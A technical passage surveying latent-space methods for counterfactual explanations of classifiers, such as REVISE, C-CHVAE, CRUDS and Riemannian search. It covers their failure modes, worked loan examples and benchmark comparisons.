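REVISE multiplies the distance by λ, not the prediction loss as Wachter and colleagues do, so λ has to be small enough for the decision to flip. For the two-rating lender, with the squared score as the loss and the squared distance from (0, 0), the latent search minimises

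s² + λ‖D(z)‖² = (2z − 2)² + 2λz²

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = 2/(2 + λ).

| λ | z | Score | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.10 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | −0.01 | 1.41 |

With λ = 0.5, the search settles at (0.8, 0.8), where the lender still refuses. More steps wouldn't help, because the two terms already balance there. The remedy is to lower λ and search again.

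As in the search over inputs, the target also has to lie slightly past the boundary. With a target score of t, the formula becomes z = (2 + t)/(2 + λ), so the search crosses the boundary only if λ is smaller than t. Cross-entropy allows a larger λ. If the lender's score is the log-odds of approval, the search crosses the boundary whenever λ is below 0.25.

Since REVISE returns the first candidate that flips the decision, a very small λ doesn't push the counterfactual far past the boundary. But when the code has several dimensions, the distance term also guides where the search crosses the boundary, and a very small λ removes that guidance. *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022) therefore allowed REVISE up to 500 gradient steps for each λ and searched for the value that gave the smallest change to the input.

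On credit-card data, λ made almost no difference to the distance. Joshi and colleagues varied it from 0.00001 to 10 with a linear classifier, and the mean distance from the client to the counterfactual stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9. The median number of changed features was always nine, but the mean change in the code grew from 0.007 to 0.48. A change of 0.007 probably alters the decoded record very little, so most of the distance probably came from the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the client, which was present before the search began.

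### Closeness between codes

C-CHVAE avoids this problem by measuring the latent distance instead:

d_L(x, x′) = ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

Measuring distance between latent codes avoids having to decide how far a nurse is from an engineer, or how much income is equivalent to one loan. In *CF-OPT*, Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024) suggest using latent distance when the input space has no meaningful distance. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) also measures closeness between latent codes, using a pretrained VAE.

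Latent distance still gives relative weights to different changes, but training the autoencoder sets these weights, and nobody chose them for this purpose. If one unit of the first number in a code adds £1,000 to an applicant's income and one unit of the second adds £20,000, the two moves are the same latent distance, though an applicant would not consider them equal. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start could also change which counterfactual is closest. Latent distance makes sense when there is no sensible distance between inputs. Whichever distance is used, it makes sense to report the changes in the original features.

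### The target score

Latent-CF normally aims for a probability of 0.5, the decision boundary. JuliaTrustworthyAI's tutorial requires a probability of 0.95 when it turns a handwritten eight into a three. A higher target usually makes sense for digits because an image on the boundary may look like a mixture of both classes.

The same target can be a poor choice for a loan. If the two-rating lender's score is the log-odds of approval, a probability of 0.95 requires a score of 2.94. The code then has to reach 2.47 instead of 1, and the distance from the query grows from 1.41 to 3.50. If the ratings follow a standard normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants have a rating that high. The explanation would describe a profile that almost no applicant has, although a much more common one would have got the loan.

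### Plain or variational, and where the code may go

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran Latent-CF with a plain autoencoder and with a VAE, and found little or no benefit from the VAE on their quality measures. But the explanations differed. On loan data, the search with the plain autoencoder raised income by 24 per cent on average and cut the debt-to-income ratio by 26 per cent. With the VAE, income fell by 2 per cent and the ratio rose by 16 per cent. The classifier was the same in both cases, so each explanation depended partly on the choice of autoencoder.

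One advantage of a VAE is that its codes roughly follow a known distribution, which makes it possible to detect when the search is leaving the region of real codes. CF-OPT uses this to explain a more complicated system than a classifier. In its main example, a neural network takes a map from the game Warcraft and predicts how hard each area is to cross, and a solver then finds the easiest path. The counterfactual is a similar map on which another path is best. When Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues searched over pixels, they got a map that looked the same as the original but led to another path. When they searched over codes, the terrain itself changed.

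Their limit on z relies on a property of normal distributions in many dimensions. Each number in a 64-number code is usually close to zero, but the squared length of the code is a sum of 64 squares that average 1. The length is therefore nearly always close to 8, with a mean of 7.97. CF-OPT adds the penalty

β(‖z‖ − 7.97)²

which keeps the code near a thin spherical shell. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues checked whether the codes of their training maps really lie there. The theory puts 84.4 per cent of codes within 1 of the expected length, and the actual share was 84.8 per cent.

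A more obvious penalty, β‖z‖², pulls the code towards zero, where the density is highest but hardly any real codes lie. In tests on 40 maps, the objective rose steeply with β under this penalty and barely changed under the shell penalty. The comparison is partly circular because the objective includes the penalty. With β = 10, a typical real code adds about 640 to the objective under β‖z‖² and 5 under the shell penalty. A stronger shell penalty also lowered the reconstruction error of the counterfactual maps, which is better evidence, although it also relies on an autoencoder.

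The shell only suits long codes. With a single normally distributed number, values near zero are the most common, and a shell penalty would push the search away from them. C-CHVAE's limit is looser because it only keeps codes between the lowest and highest training values. If those are −4 and 4 in each of 64 dimensions, the corners of the permitted box are 32 from zero, four times as far as real codes.

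Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, choose the destination in advance instead. They train a VAE on the classifier's own decisions and give each class several clusters of codes. Their method, LAPACE, then walks in a straight line from the query's code z0 to the centre c of each cluster in the target class:

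z = (1 − τ)z0 + τc, for τ from 0 to 1

LAPACE decodes each point along the way and checks the classifier's decision, so it needs no gradients. For the two-rating lender, suppose a cluster of approved applicants is centred at 1.5. With steps of 0.05, the first approved point is at τ = 0.70, where both ratings are 1.05. Someone who wants a safer margin can choose a later point. In tests on four tabular datasets, LAPACE always found a valid counterfactual and had the best local outlier factors of the methods compared, but counterfactuals based on nearest neighbours were closer to the query. Validity is guaranteed only if the classifier puts the decoded centres in the right class, which Jiang and colleagues say users must check after training.

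### Categories, counts and bills that contradict each other

Tabular data also contain categories and counts, which an ordinary decoder would turn into meaningless fractions. C-CHVAE gives each feature its own probability distribution. For one of its credit datasets, the decoder uses a log-normal distribution for monthly income, which can't be negative, and a Poisson distribution for the number of late payments. For categories, it outputs a probability for each option.

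REVISE uses a similar autoencoder for the credit-card data, with a code of five numbers for 12 attributes. The table shows some of its suggestions for a client whom the classifier expects to default, next to those of Ustun and colleagues' integer program:

| Feature | Client | REVISE, linear classifier | REVISE, neural network | Integer program, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bill in six months | 2,240 | 3,461 | 1,549 | unchanged |
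| Most recent bill | 2,050 | 1,768 | 2,060 | unchanged |
| Highest payment in six months | 110 | 100 | 17 | unchanged |
| Most recent payment | 80 | 28 | 0 | 6,010 |
| Months with high spending | 6 | 0.05 | 1.9 | unchanged |
| Months overdue | 12 | 1.05 | 0.4 | unchanged |

For the neural network, REVISE's counterfactual has a most recent bill of 2,060 but a highest bill in six months of only 1,549. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction, which occurs in all three neural-network examples they print. The integer program makes the same kind of error, raising the most recent payment to 6,010 while leaving the highest payment at 110.

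The decoder can make this mistake because it produces each bill separately, using the same code for both. It has learned that the two bills tend to rise and fall together, but nothing forces one to be at least as large as the other. The fractions appear because Joshi and colleagues modelled the numbers of months as positive real numbers.

They suggest searching over the inputs instead, with explicit constraints and a penalty for leaving the manifold. LAPACE can correct the latent code z as it moves through the latent space. If a decoded record breaks a rule, LAPACE takes gradient steps on z to reduce the violation until the rule holds or it reaches the step limit. In tests with five randomly chosen rules per applicant, it always found a valid counterfactual that obeyed them. But overwriting the values that broke the rules also worked every time, so these tests don't show that the correction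 is necessary.

Categorical features remain difficult for VAEs. Jiang and colleagues trained random forests on records generated by their VAE, then tested them on held-out real records. On credit data without categorical features, these forests were 71 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for forests trained on real records. On income data, where seven of the 13 features were categorical, the figures were 81 and 94 per cent.

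### Holding immutable features fixed

C-CHVAE gives immutable features, such as an applicant's age, to both the encoder and the decoder, and generates only the other features. For a 22-year-old, the search therefore looks for changes that are typical among people of that age. If the model generated age too and the applicant's real age were restored after decoding, the other features would suit someone of a different age.

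Joshi and colleagues applied the same idea to a model that predicts whether a twin weighing under 2 kilograms will survive its first year. They fixed the child's sex and birth month and let the search change 121 features of the parents' medical history. For one case, one version of the model cut the number of earlier births from eight to one, and another added diabetes as a risk factor. The researchers say these results only demonstrate the method and aren't practical advice. Conditioning fixes only the features that researchers specify, so they have to specify every feature that nobody can change.

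### Latent-CF on digits and loans

Balasubramanian and colleagues included Latent-CF in their tests on handwritten fours and nines and on loan data from 1,000 Lending Club borrowers who the classifier predicted would default. A higher density score in the table is better, because it means the new values are more common in the target class.

| Task and method | Density score | Features changed | Seconds |
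|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain gradient | 0.105 | 96.9% | 0.32 |
| Digits, L1 with MAD | 0.131 | 46.5% | 0.41 |
| Digits, prototype | 0.129 | 15.5% | 7.30 |
| Digits, Latent-CF | 0.133 | 29.7% | 1.38 |
| Loans, plain gradient | 0.039 | 83.3% | 0.72 |
| Loans, prototype | 0.041 | 74.0% | 2.57 |
| Loans, Latent-CF | 0.043 | 83.3% | 0.21 |

Latent-CF was about five times as fast as the prototype method on digits and 12 times as fast on loans. Some of this advantage comes from the implementation, because Latent-CF computed gradients directly, while the prototype method, which was built to work with any model, did not. The prototype method changed half as many pixels as Latent-CF, but it tended to add stray ones around the digit, while Latent-CF's images looked clean.

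The density score is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because it averages over the features one at a time and so can't detect unrealistic combinations. Suppose the two-rating lender's accepted applicants all have nearly equal ratings from the two agencies, both above 1, and higher ratings are rarer. Only a profile with nearly equal ratings is then realistic. But a profile with ratings of 1.8 and 1.1 would get a better score than one with 1.8 from both agencies, because 1.1 is more common than 1.8. The images are therefore more convincing evidence of realism than the score.

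One borrower with a predicted default probability of 98.3 per cent received these suggestions:

| | Original | Plain gradient | Prototype | Latent-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default probability | 98.3% | 49.3% | 48.9% | 47.3% |
| Loan | $30,000 | $13,200 | $17,500 | $22,000 |
| Annual income | $88,800 | $177,800 | $126,700 | $99,000 |
| Credit score | 544 | 639 | 649 | 653 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 24.9 | 12.5 | 22.3 | 11.8 |
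| Interest rate | 18.0% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 15.5% |

Plain gradient search doubles the income and more than halves the loan. Latent-CF raises the income by only 11 per cent and cuts the loan by less, but it raises the credit score by more. This looks more attainable, although all five numbers still have to change and raising a credit score by 109 points is hard.

### Faces and hidden correlations

Latent search can also show what an image classifier has learned. Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond hair in photographs of faces. They trained one only on black-haired men and blond women, so that hair colour and gender were perfectly correlated. They then used the same VAE to search for counterfactuals with the other hair colour for both classifiers, and used a separate classifier to predict the gender of the person in each image.

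The gender label changed in 43 per cent of the counterfactuals for the deliberately biased classifier and in 17 per cent of those for the other classifier. Since the VAE was the same, the difference must come from the classifiers. It is less clear why the label changed in the 17 per cent. Most of the blond people in the ordinary training data were women too, so the second classifier may have learned a weaker form of the bias, or the VAE itself may have linked blond hair with women.

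### Realistic counterfactuals ask for more

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested C-CHVAE on artificial data with three clusters and a classifier that used only a point's height. Growing Spheres and an integer program moved points in the lower right cluster straight up into an empty corner. C-CHVAE moved most of them to areas with data, which also required moving them sideways. On two real credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were outliers less often than those of three other methods, by up to 20 percentage points. They were also more often connected to real accepted applicants by a chain of short steps.

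To measure how much a counterfactual demands, they used percentiles. If Q_k(x) is the share of people at or below a value of feature k, the total shift is

Σ |Q_k(x′) − Q_k(x0)|

and the maximum shift is the largest single term. In their invented example, raising a monthly income of $2,500 to $10,000 moves an applicant from the 40th to the 95th percentile, a shift of 55 points. On one of the credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals had larger total and maximum shifts than those of the other methods. On the other dataset, the maximum shift was larger. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that "faithful" counterfactuals, by which they mean plausible ones, are harder to attain.

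The two-rating lender example shows the same pattern. If the ratings follow a standard normal distribution, the total shift is 31 points for (0.6, −0.2) and 68 for (1, 1). But the sum exaggerates the difference in effort because it counts the two ratings separately. An applicant who improves one rating will usually improve the other too, and it may be impossible to raise one while lowering the other.

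### Latent methods in a 2026 benchmark

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, compared 27 recourse methods under common conditions, using up to 50 refused people from each dataset. These are the results for the two latent methods and Wachter and colleagues' search. The last three columns are for a neural network with two hidden layers:

| Dataset and method | Valid, linear classifier | Valid, neural network | Distance from the query | Mean distance to five nearest records | Total seconds |
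|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, Wachter search | 100% | 70% | 0.17 | 0.21 | 37.7 |
| Credit, REVISE | 94% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| Credit, C-CHVAE | 100% | 100% | 2.11 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Adult, Wachter search | 68% | 44% | 0.11 | 0.41 | 8.0 |
| Adult, REVISE | 80% | 36% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 4.2 |
| Adult, C-CHVAE | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | 1.82 | 0.9 |

REVISE flipped far fewer of the neural network's decisions than of the linear classifier's, since a gradient search in the latent space can stall before reaching the decision boundary. C-CHVAE always found a counterfactual and was the fastest, but its counterfactuals were much further from the query.

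Surprisingly, the latent methods' counterfactuals were further from real records than the plain search's. The measure favours short moves. A query is a real record, so a counterfactual only 0.11 away from it can be at most 0.11 further from the query's nearest neighbours than the query is, even if the change makes no sense. This may explain REVISE's small disadvantage, but C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were more than four times as far from real records as the plain search's on both datasets.

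Poor settings could be part of the reason, because Ahmed and colleagues used published or default values and didn't tune each method. They also had to write REVISE themselves because they didn't have the original code, and they could only partly verify either latent method against its original claims. The data could also be part of the reason. The Adult records have 51 features after encoding, many of them yes-or-no indicators for categories, and every category the decoder gets wrong moves the counterfactual a long way from any real person.

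## When the latent search stops in the wrong place or gets stuck

A decoder that fits the data perfectly can still produce a poor counterfactual, because the result also depends on the path the search takes and where it stops. Downs, Chu and colleagues (2020) showed this in *CRUDS* with three artificial datasets. They gave the VAE the same parameters that had generated the data, so a poor fit could not explain any failure. REVISE, which stops as soon as the decision flips, failed in a different way on each dataset.

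### Stopping in the gap between two classes

Suppose the two-rating lender's applicants form two groups, one with both ratings near 0 and one with both ratings at 2 or above, with almost nobody in between. A latent search from (0, 0) still stops at (1, 1), where the score reaches zero. The two ratings are equal there, so the point lies on the line the decoder has learned, but hardly any applicants have ratings near it.

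In Downs and colleagues' first example, the code is a single number z with a standard normal distribution. The decoder maps nearly all codes close to x1 = −2 or x1 = 2, and the classifier's boundary is at x1 = 0. REVISE starts in the left-hand group and stops just past the boundary, in the middle of the gap between the two groups. Downs and colleagues expect this whenever the classes are easy to separate.

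Checking whether the code is a common one would not reveal the problem. According to their formulas, x1 = 0 has the code z = 0, which is the most common value of all. The decoded point is rare because the decoder stretches the codes around zero across the whole gap. Ignoring the noise that the model adds to its outputs,

density of x1 = density of z / rate at which x1 changes with z

At z = 0 the rate is about 12.5, so the density is 0.40/12.5, or 0.03. At z = 1, inside the right-hand group, the rate is about 0.005 and the density is about 49.

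The distance to real records of the target class is a better check, as long as it is measured in the original features. *Play Like Champions* (2026), which looks for ways to turn a losing game into a winning one, measures the distance from the end of the search to the closest winning code. It reports that gradient ascent tends to explore low-density regions. But codes can be close together even when the points they represent are far apart in the original features. In the example above, every point between x1 = −1 and x1 = 1 has a code between about −0.085 and 0.085, so the middle of the gap seems very close to both groups.

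Requiring a higher target probability doesn't help much either, because the classifier's probability of the target class reaches 0.99 at x1 = 0.92, which is still in the gap.

### Sampling from the target class

CRUDS, the method that Downs and colleagues propose, avoids the gap by not searching along a path at all. It uses a conditional subspace VAE, which splits the code into two parts. One part, w, carries the information that predicts the label, and the other, z, carries everything else. During training, w follows a separate normal distribution for each label, and a penalty discourages z from containing information about the label. CRUDS then produces counterfactuals in four steps:

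1. Encode the query and sample several values of z, to preserve the characteristics that don't affect the outcome.
2. Sample values of w from the distribution for the desired label.
3. Decode the pairs and discard any result that breaks a known constraint or that the person rules out.
4. Fit a decision tree to the remaining results and turn it into a list of options, with the most likely first.

Because w comes from the target class's own distribution, the counterfactuals tend to be close to real members of that class. CRUDS always produced valid counterfactuals on the three real datasets and on all but one of the synthetic ones. The table shows the results for credit-card clients who the classifier predicted would default. The middle column shows a variant that uses the same VAE but follows a gradient on w and stops when the decision flips.

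| | REVISE | Gradient on w | CRUDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Causal constraints met | 69% | 82% | 100% |
| Mean probability of the target class | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Distance from the query | 1.41 | 1.28 | 4.03 |

One of the constraints is that the highest bill in six months must be at least as large as the most recent one. The 69 per cent for REVISE is an average over the individual constraints, and far fewer of its counterfactuals satisfied all of them. The gradient variant met more constraints than REVISE and stayed slightly closer to the query, so splitting the code seems to help even without sampling. Sampling from the whole target class makes the counterfactuals more typical but puts them almost three times as far from the query as REVISE's.

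For example, a 36-year-old in Germany wanted to borrow 7,297 marks over 60 months. REVISE suggested being a year younger and borrowing slightly more, while CRUDS suggested borrowing 5,738 marks over 48 months, after building up funds in a checking and a savings account.

CRUDS learns from recorded outcomes and doesn't need access to the classifier. Its counterfactuals are therefore valid only where the classifier's predictions match those outcomes, so users should check each one.

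It can also learn misleading relationships, as the remaining synthetic dataset shows. In this simulation, a lender considers income, savings and a credit score, but the score is missing from the data. A high score makes approval more likely and also goes with lower savings, because it reflects a history of spending. As a result, savings appear to hurt an application in the recorded data, although they actually help. For an applicant with an income of 60,000 and savings of −1,446, CRUDS produced a counterfactual with an income of 104,435 and savings of −17,155. Its validity dropped to 90 per cent. The only constraint was that savings should rise with income, and CRUDS met it 2 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for REVISE. The error can't be detected from the data alone, but someone who knows about lending would notice that more debt should not help.

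### Crossing the boundary at an unlikely place

The second example of Downs and colleagues also has a group at x1 = −2 that the classifier rejects and a group at x1 = 2 that it accepts. A second feature, x2, varies around 0 in both groups. The S-shaped decision boundary runs along x2 = 1 above the left-hand group, passes through the gap between the groups, and continues along x2 = −1 below the right-hand group.

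For a query at (−2, 0), the boundary is 1 unit straight up, while the centre of the accepted group is 4 units to the right. REVISE goes up because, at the query, the probability of acceptance rises about 150 times as fast with x2 as with x1, so the gradient contains almost no information about the accepted group. The counterfactual, near (−2, 1), is valid and close, but fewer than 1 per cent of codes decode to such a high x2.

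This failure is harder to notice than a stop in an empty gap, because there are real records nearby. The sign is that most of those neighbours are in the wrong class. Repeating the search from several slightly different codes or with a retrained classifier also helps, because the boundary's position is poorly determined where data are scarce.

One repair is to move towards the centre of the target class instead of following the gradient. *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) trains an autoencoder so that the codes of each class form a normal distribution with its own mean. As in CRUDS, a separate code holds the characteristics unrelated to the label, but here the labels are the classifier's own decisions. Like LAPACE, the method then decodes points along a straight line, in this case from the query's code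 to the mean of the target class. The separate code doesn't change, so when a handwritten one becomes a seven, for example, the slant and thickness of the strokes stay the same.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with gradient descent in the latent space of a VAE, using their own implementation of Latent-CF:

| Dataset | Valid, towards the class mean | Valid, gradient | Distance, towards the class mean | Distance, gradient |
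|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one to seven | 89.5% | 77.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Adult | 90.3% | 84.2% | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| Lending Club | 92.1% | 76.3% | 3.53 | 1.65 |

The new method took less than a hundredth of a second per query, while gradient descent took between 1.6 and 3.6 seconds. The new method's validity may be below 100 per cent partly because it accepts only points whose score is within a small tolerance of 0.5, and large steps can skip over that range.

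Moving towards the class mean avoids the unlikely crossing, but the search can still stop where there are few data. In the S-shaped example, a straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) reaches the boundary at (0, 0), where there are hardly any data, so the search has to continue past the boundary. LAPACE allows this because it returns the whole path to each cluster centre. Jiang and colleagues tested the first valid point, the cluster centre and the point halfway between them in latent space. Later points were more plausible and survived retraining of the classifier more often, but were further from the query. The centre itself is a poor choice for a personal explanation because every applicant then receives the same few profiles.

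A class may also need more than one centre. If accepted applicants form two clusters, with codes around 1 and 3, their overall mean is 2, which may lie in an empty gap. LAPACE's VAE learns a separate centre for each cluster, with five per class in the tests on tabular data, so a path is less likely to lead to an average that resembles no real applicant.

### Reaching the end of the manifold

In the third example, the data form a circle with an opening on the right, like the letter C. The points run anticlockwise from 18 degrees to 342 degrees, and the classifier accepts those in the upper right, between 18 and about 90 degrees. A query at 315 degrees, in the lower right, has a 0.03 probability of acceptance, which rises as the query moves towards the opening. The search follows the gradient to the end of the arc at 342 degrees, where the probability is only 0.17. The accepted points are just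 across the opening, but no code decodes to a point in the opening itself.

To reach them, the search would have to go back around the circle, and the probability would fall below 0.001 before it rose. A gradient search would not take this route because it moves in the direction that increases the probability. The formulas of Downs and colleagues place nearly half of the refused points on the part of the arc where the gradient leads to the dead end.

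A practitioner can recognise a dead end when the code keeps changing but the decoded input and the probability almost stop changing. In this example, moving z from −3 to −4 shifts the decoded point by less than half a degree. The search may run to its step limit without flipping the prediction, so a low flip rate on queries from one part of the data is another warning.

A failed gradient search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. C-CHVAE's message "No counterfactual consistent with data distribution" is somewhat better evidence that none exists, because Pawelczyk and colleagues designed the method to sample codes in every direction. But it can still miss a counterfactual if the samples are too sparse or the permitted range is too narrow.

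Following the line to a class centre also solves this problem if the codes unroll the C, as they do here. The path from the query's code passes through the refused points on the far side of the circle and reaches the first accepted point at about 90 degrees. That point is valid and realistic, but it isn't the closest. It lies 1.85 from the query, while the accepted point on the other side of the opening is 1.04 away.

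Another option is to start the search in the target class. *GenFacts* (2025), a method for time series, originally started at the query's code and added a penalty that pulled the search towards a prototype, the mean code of the query's nearest neighbours in the target class. Starting at the prototype instead succeeded more often and converged faster. The distance term then pulls the counterfactual back towards the query. Since the search starts with a valid candidate, it can keep the valid one it finds closest to the query.

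### Flat gradients

A search can also stall where the classifier's output barely changes. Suppose a lender's classifier gives an applicant a 0.1 per cent probability of approval, and the search minimises the squared difference between this probability and 0.5. The gradient of this loss with respect to the log-odds is only about −0.001. With cross-entropy it would be about −1, so changing the loss may be enough to restart the search.

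This doesn't help if the search moves but stops too soon. *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens with images. Real images of different digits form separate regions, and a classifier trained on pixels can place its boundary anywhere in the empty space between them. Training with cross-entropy encourages a steep transition at the boundary, so the probability of the target class is nearly flat on either side, close to 0 on one and close to 1 on the other.

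The classifier's probability changes even more abruptly in a VAE's latent space, because the VAE uses most of that space for real images and compresses the empty regions into thin layers. A small change to the latent code can therefore raise the target digit's probability from almost 0 to almost 1. The search stops there, although the image may not look like the target digit yet.

Theobald and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers and plotted their predicted probabilities along a straight line between the latent codes of two digits. The curves were steep, and some had several peaks where a search could get stuck. In one attempt to turn a three into an eight, REVISE with an ensemble of classifiers was stuck on such a peak for more than 200 steps and returned an unrealistic image. Averaging over the ensemble helped little because it smoothed the probabilities only in the thin layer between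 the classes.

Their method, Clarity, trains the classifiers on the codes instead of the images. With M classifiers C₁, …, C_M, it minimises

average over m of ℓ(C_m(z), target) + λ × distance(z, z0)

The probability now changes gradually along the path, so the search continues until the image is clearly in the target class. The search is also about ten times faster, because it runs the decoder only once, at the end. In the 2022 experiments, the code classifiers were 96 per cent accurate on handwritten digits, compared with about 99 per cent for the image classifiers. In a shorter version published in 2024, Theobald and colleagues report 98 per cent.

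The evidence that Clarity's counterfactuals are better consists mainly of example images. For instance, Clarity produced clear digits when changing a three to an eight and an eight to a zero, while REVISE with an ensemble did not. Clarity also explains only its own classifiers, which is a larger limitation. To use it, a hospital that already has an image classifier would have to replace that classifier with one trained on codes.

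A plateau is easy to spot in the search history because the probability stays flat for many steps and then jumps. An ensemble's uncertainty gives another warning. After the failed change from three to eight, the image classifiers were much less certain about the result than about the original three. With Clarity, the uncertainty was about the same before and after the change.

Other fixes work with an existing classifier. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) smooths the gradient, which helped its search find counterfactuals where other methods got stuck on plateaus or in local minima. In medical imaging, *ACAT* (2023) examined a method that shifts the latent code once, along the gradient computed at the query. In several cases, no size of shift gave a low enough probability of a lesion. Recomputing the gradient after each small step brought the probability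 below 0.2 within 20 steps in both examples shown, and then to 0. *LeapFactual* (2025) warns that vanishing gradients become a bigger problem with many classes, because the path may pass through regions of other classes.

### Measuring steps by their effect on the input

A latent search moving towards the decision boundary can also pass through codes that no training input maps to. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) address this in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* by changing how the search measures a step.

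Equal steps in z are not equal steps in x. If J is the matrix of rates at which the decoded features change with the code, a small step dz changes the input by about J dz. The squared length of this change is

dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz

In Downs and colleagues' first example, J is a single number, about 12.5 in the middle of the gap and 0.005 inside the right-hand group. The same step in z therefore changes the input about 2,500 times as much in the middle of the gap as inside that group. A Riemannian metric is a matrix that assigns lengths to steps in this way and may vary from place to place.

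JᵀJ alone does not show whether the decoder has seen data near a code. Pegios and colleagues therefore use a decoder that outputs both a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), and make σ grow with distance from the training codes. Their metric is

M(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

where J_μ and J_σ contain the rates of change of the mean and the standard deviation. The second term is large where uncertainty rises quickly, as it does at the edge of the data. The search then updates the code by

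r = M(z)⁻¹∇loss

z ← z − η r/‖r‖

where η is the step size. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1), and M is diagonal with entries 1 and 100 because changing the second number in the code leads out of the data. An ordinary search changes both numbers equally. Here r = (1, 0.01), so the search changes almost only the first. Dividing by ‖r‖ keeps the steps from shrinking to nothing near the edge.

Pegios and colleagues tested this on a wavy surface in three dimensions with a hole in the middle. The ordinary search passed through the hole, while the Riemannian search went around it. The metric penalizes crossing an empty region but doesn't prevent it, so a path can still cross one if there is no better route. If the latent code is a single number, there is no way around. In the first example of Downs and colleagues, the Riemannian search would have to cross the same gap as the ordinary search, and it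 could still stop in the gap if it stopped at the first change of decision.

On the Adult income data, Pegios and colleagues used a code of five numbers and searched for counterfactuals for 7,859 people. These are the results without a distance term in the loss:

| Steps | Search | Distance to nearest training record | L1 distance from the query | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ordinary | 0.20 | 2.97 | 0.99 |
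| 50 | Riemannian | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 0.33 | 3.37 | 0.99 |
| 100 | Riemannian | 0.06 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 150 | Ordinary | 0.41 | 3.65 | 0.99 |
| 150 | Riemannian | 0.05 | 1.80 | 0.97 |

The Riemannian counterfactuals are much closer to real records, but the search takes longer to flip decisions. Stopping it after 50 steps would leave 30 per cent of people without a counterfactual.

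The table probably exaggerates the Riemannian search's advantage. The distances cover only valid counterfactuals, so the Riemannian figures at 50 steps leave out the people whose decisions were harder to flip. The ordinary search also kept running after it had flipped nearly every decision, and drifted further from the data. Adding a distance term to the ordinary search reduced its distance to the nearest record at 50 steps from 0.20 to 0.12, which is still twice the Riemannian search's distance at 100 steps without that term. Pegios and colleagues also compared the first counterfactuals to reach a given confidence, and the Riemannian ones were again more realistic.

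On a second credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the Riemannian search had only a small advantage. After 150 steps, the distance to the nearest record was 0.024 for the Riemannian search and 0.026 for the ordinary one, and the flip rates were 93 and 100 per cent. Plotting this distance during an ordinary search is therefore a useful check before adopting the more complicated method. If the distance stays low, the Riemannian metric can improve little. The method also requires a reliable σ(z), which existing techniques provide mainly for short codes, and calculating J takes a lot of computation for large decoders.

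### Following a whole path through images

A search over images can stay near the data and still fail to change the class that people see. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Riemannian search with StyleGAN2, a generator that can make subtle changes to detailed images. The search often ended at an adversarial example, a realistic image that still showed the original class. One version measured changes in pixels and another measured them in the features of the classifier being explained, and neither measure reliably matches what people see.

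Their own method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), measures changes with the features of a separate network trained to resist adversarial attacks. It also optimises a whole path of codes:

1. Draw a straight line in latent space from the query to a real image of the target class.
2. Keep both ends fixed and move the points between them to make the path as short and smooth as possible under the new metric.
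3. Release the far end and minimise the path's length together with the prediction loss, giving the loss more and more weight.
4. At regular intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the query and already in the target class, make it the new end, and continue.

Starting from a real target image provides information about the target class that the gradient at the query does not. The repeated shortening then brings the counterfactual closer to the query.

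Zaher and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The first realism score compares the features of generated and real images, and the second does the same with more robust features. Lower scores are better on both. The semantic margin is positive when a counterfactual is surrounded in feature space mainly by images of the target class.

| Method | Flip rate | Standard realism score | Robust realism score | Semantic margin |
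|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Gradient without a distance term | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Riemannian, pixels | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

REVISE has the highest flip rate but the worst semantic margin, so the flip rate alone is misleading. The last two columns favour PCG because it optimises distances between robust features. PCG also has the best standard realism score, though its lead there is smaller. It requires a generator good enough to reproduce the query. Zaher and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 from scratch on two datasets, which took about 140 GPU-hours for each.

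## When the autoencoder hides what the classifier does

Latent search starts from D(E(x0)), the reconstruction of the query x0, and the classifier's output for the reconstruction may differ from its output for the query. A better path through the latent space can't correct this error, which is present before the search begins.

Suppose the two-rating lender, whose score is 3x1 − x2 − 2, has approved an applicant with ratings of 0.8 and 0.2, and so a score of 0.2. An auditor wants to know what change would have led to a refusal. The autoencoder replaces both ratings with their average, so the search starts from (0.5, 0.5), which scores −1 and is already a refusal. A search that stops at the first change of decision returns this point without taking a step. The auditor reads that the lender would have refused the applicant if the first rating had been 0.3 lower and the second 0.3 higher. This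 is true, but the whole change is reconstruction error. The nearest counterfactual, (0.74, 0.22), is 0.06 from the applicant's ratings, while (0.5, 0.5) is 0.42 away.

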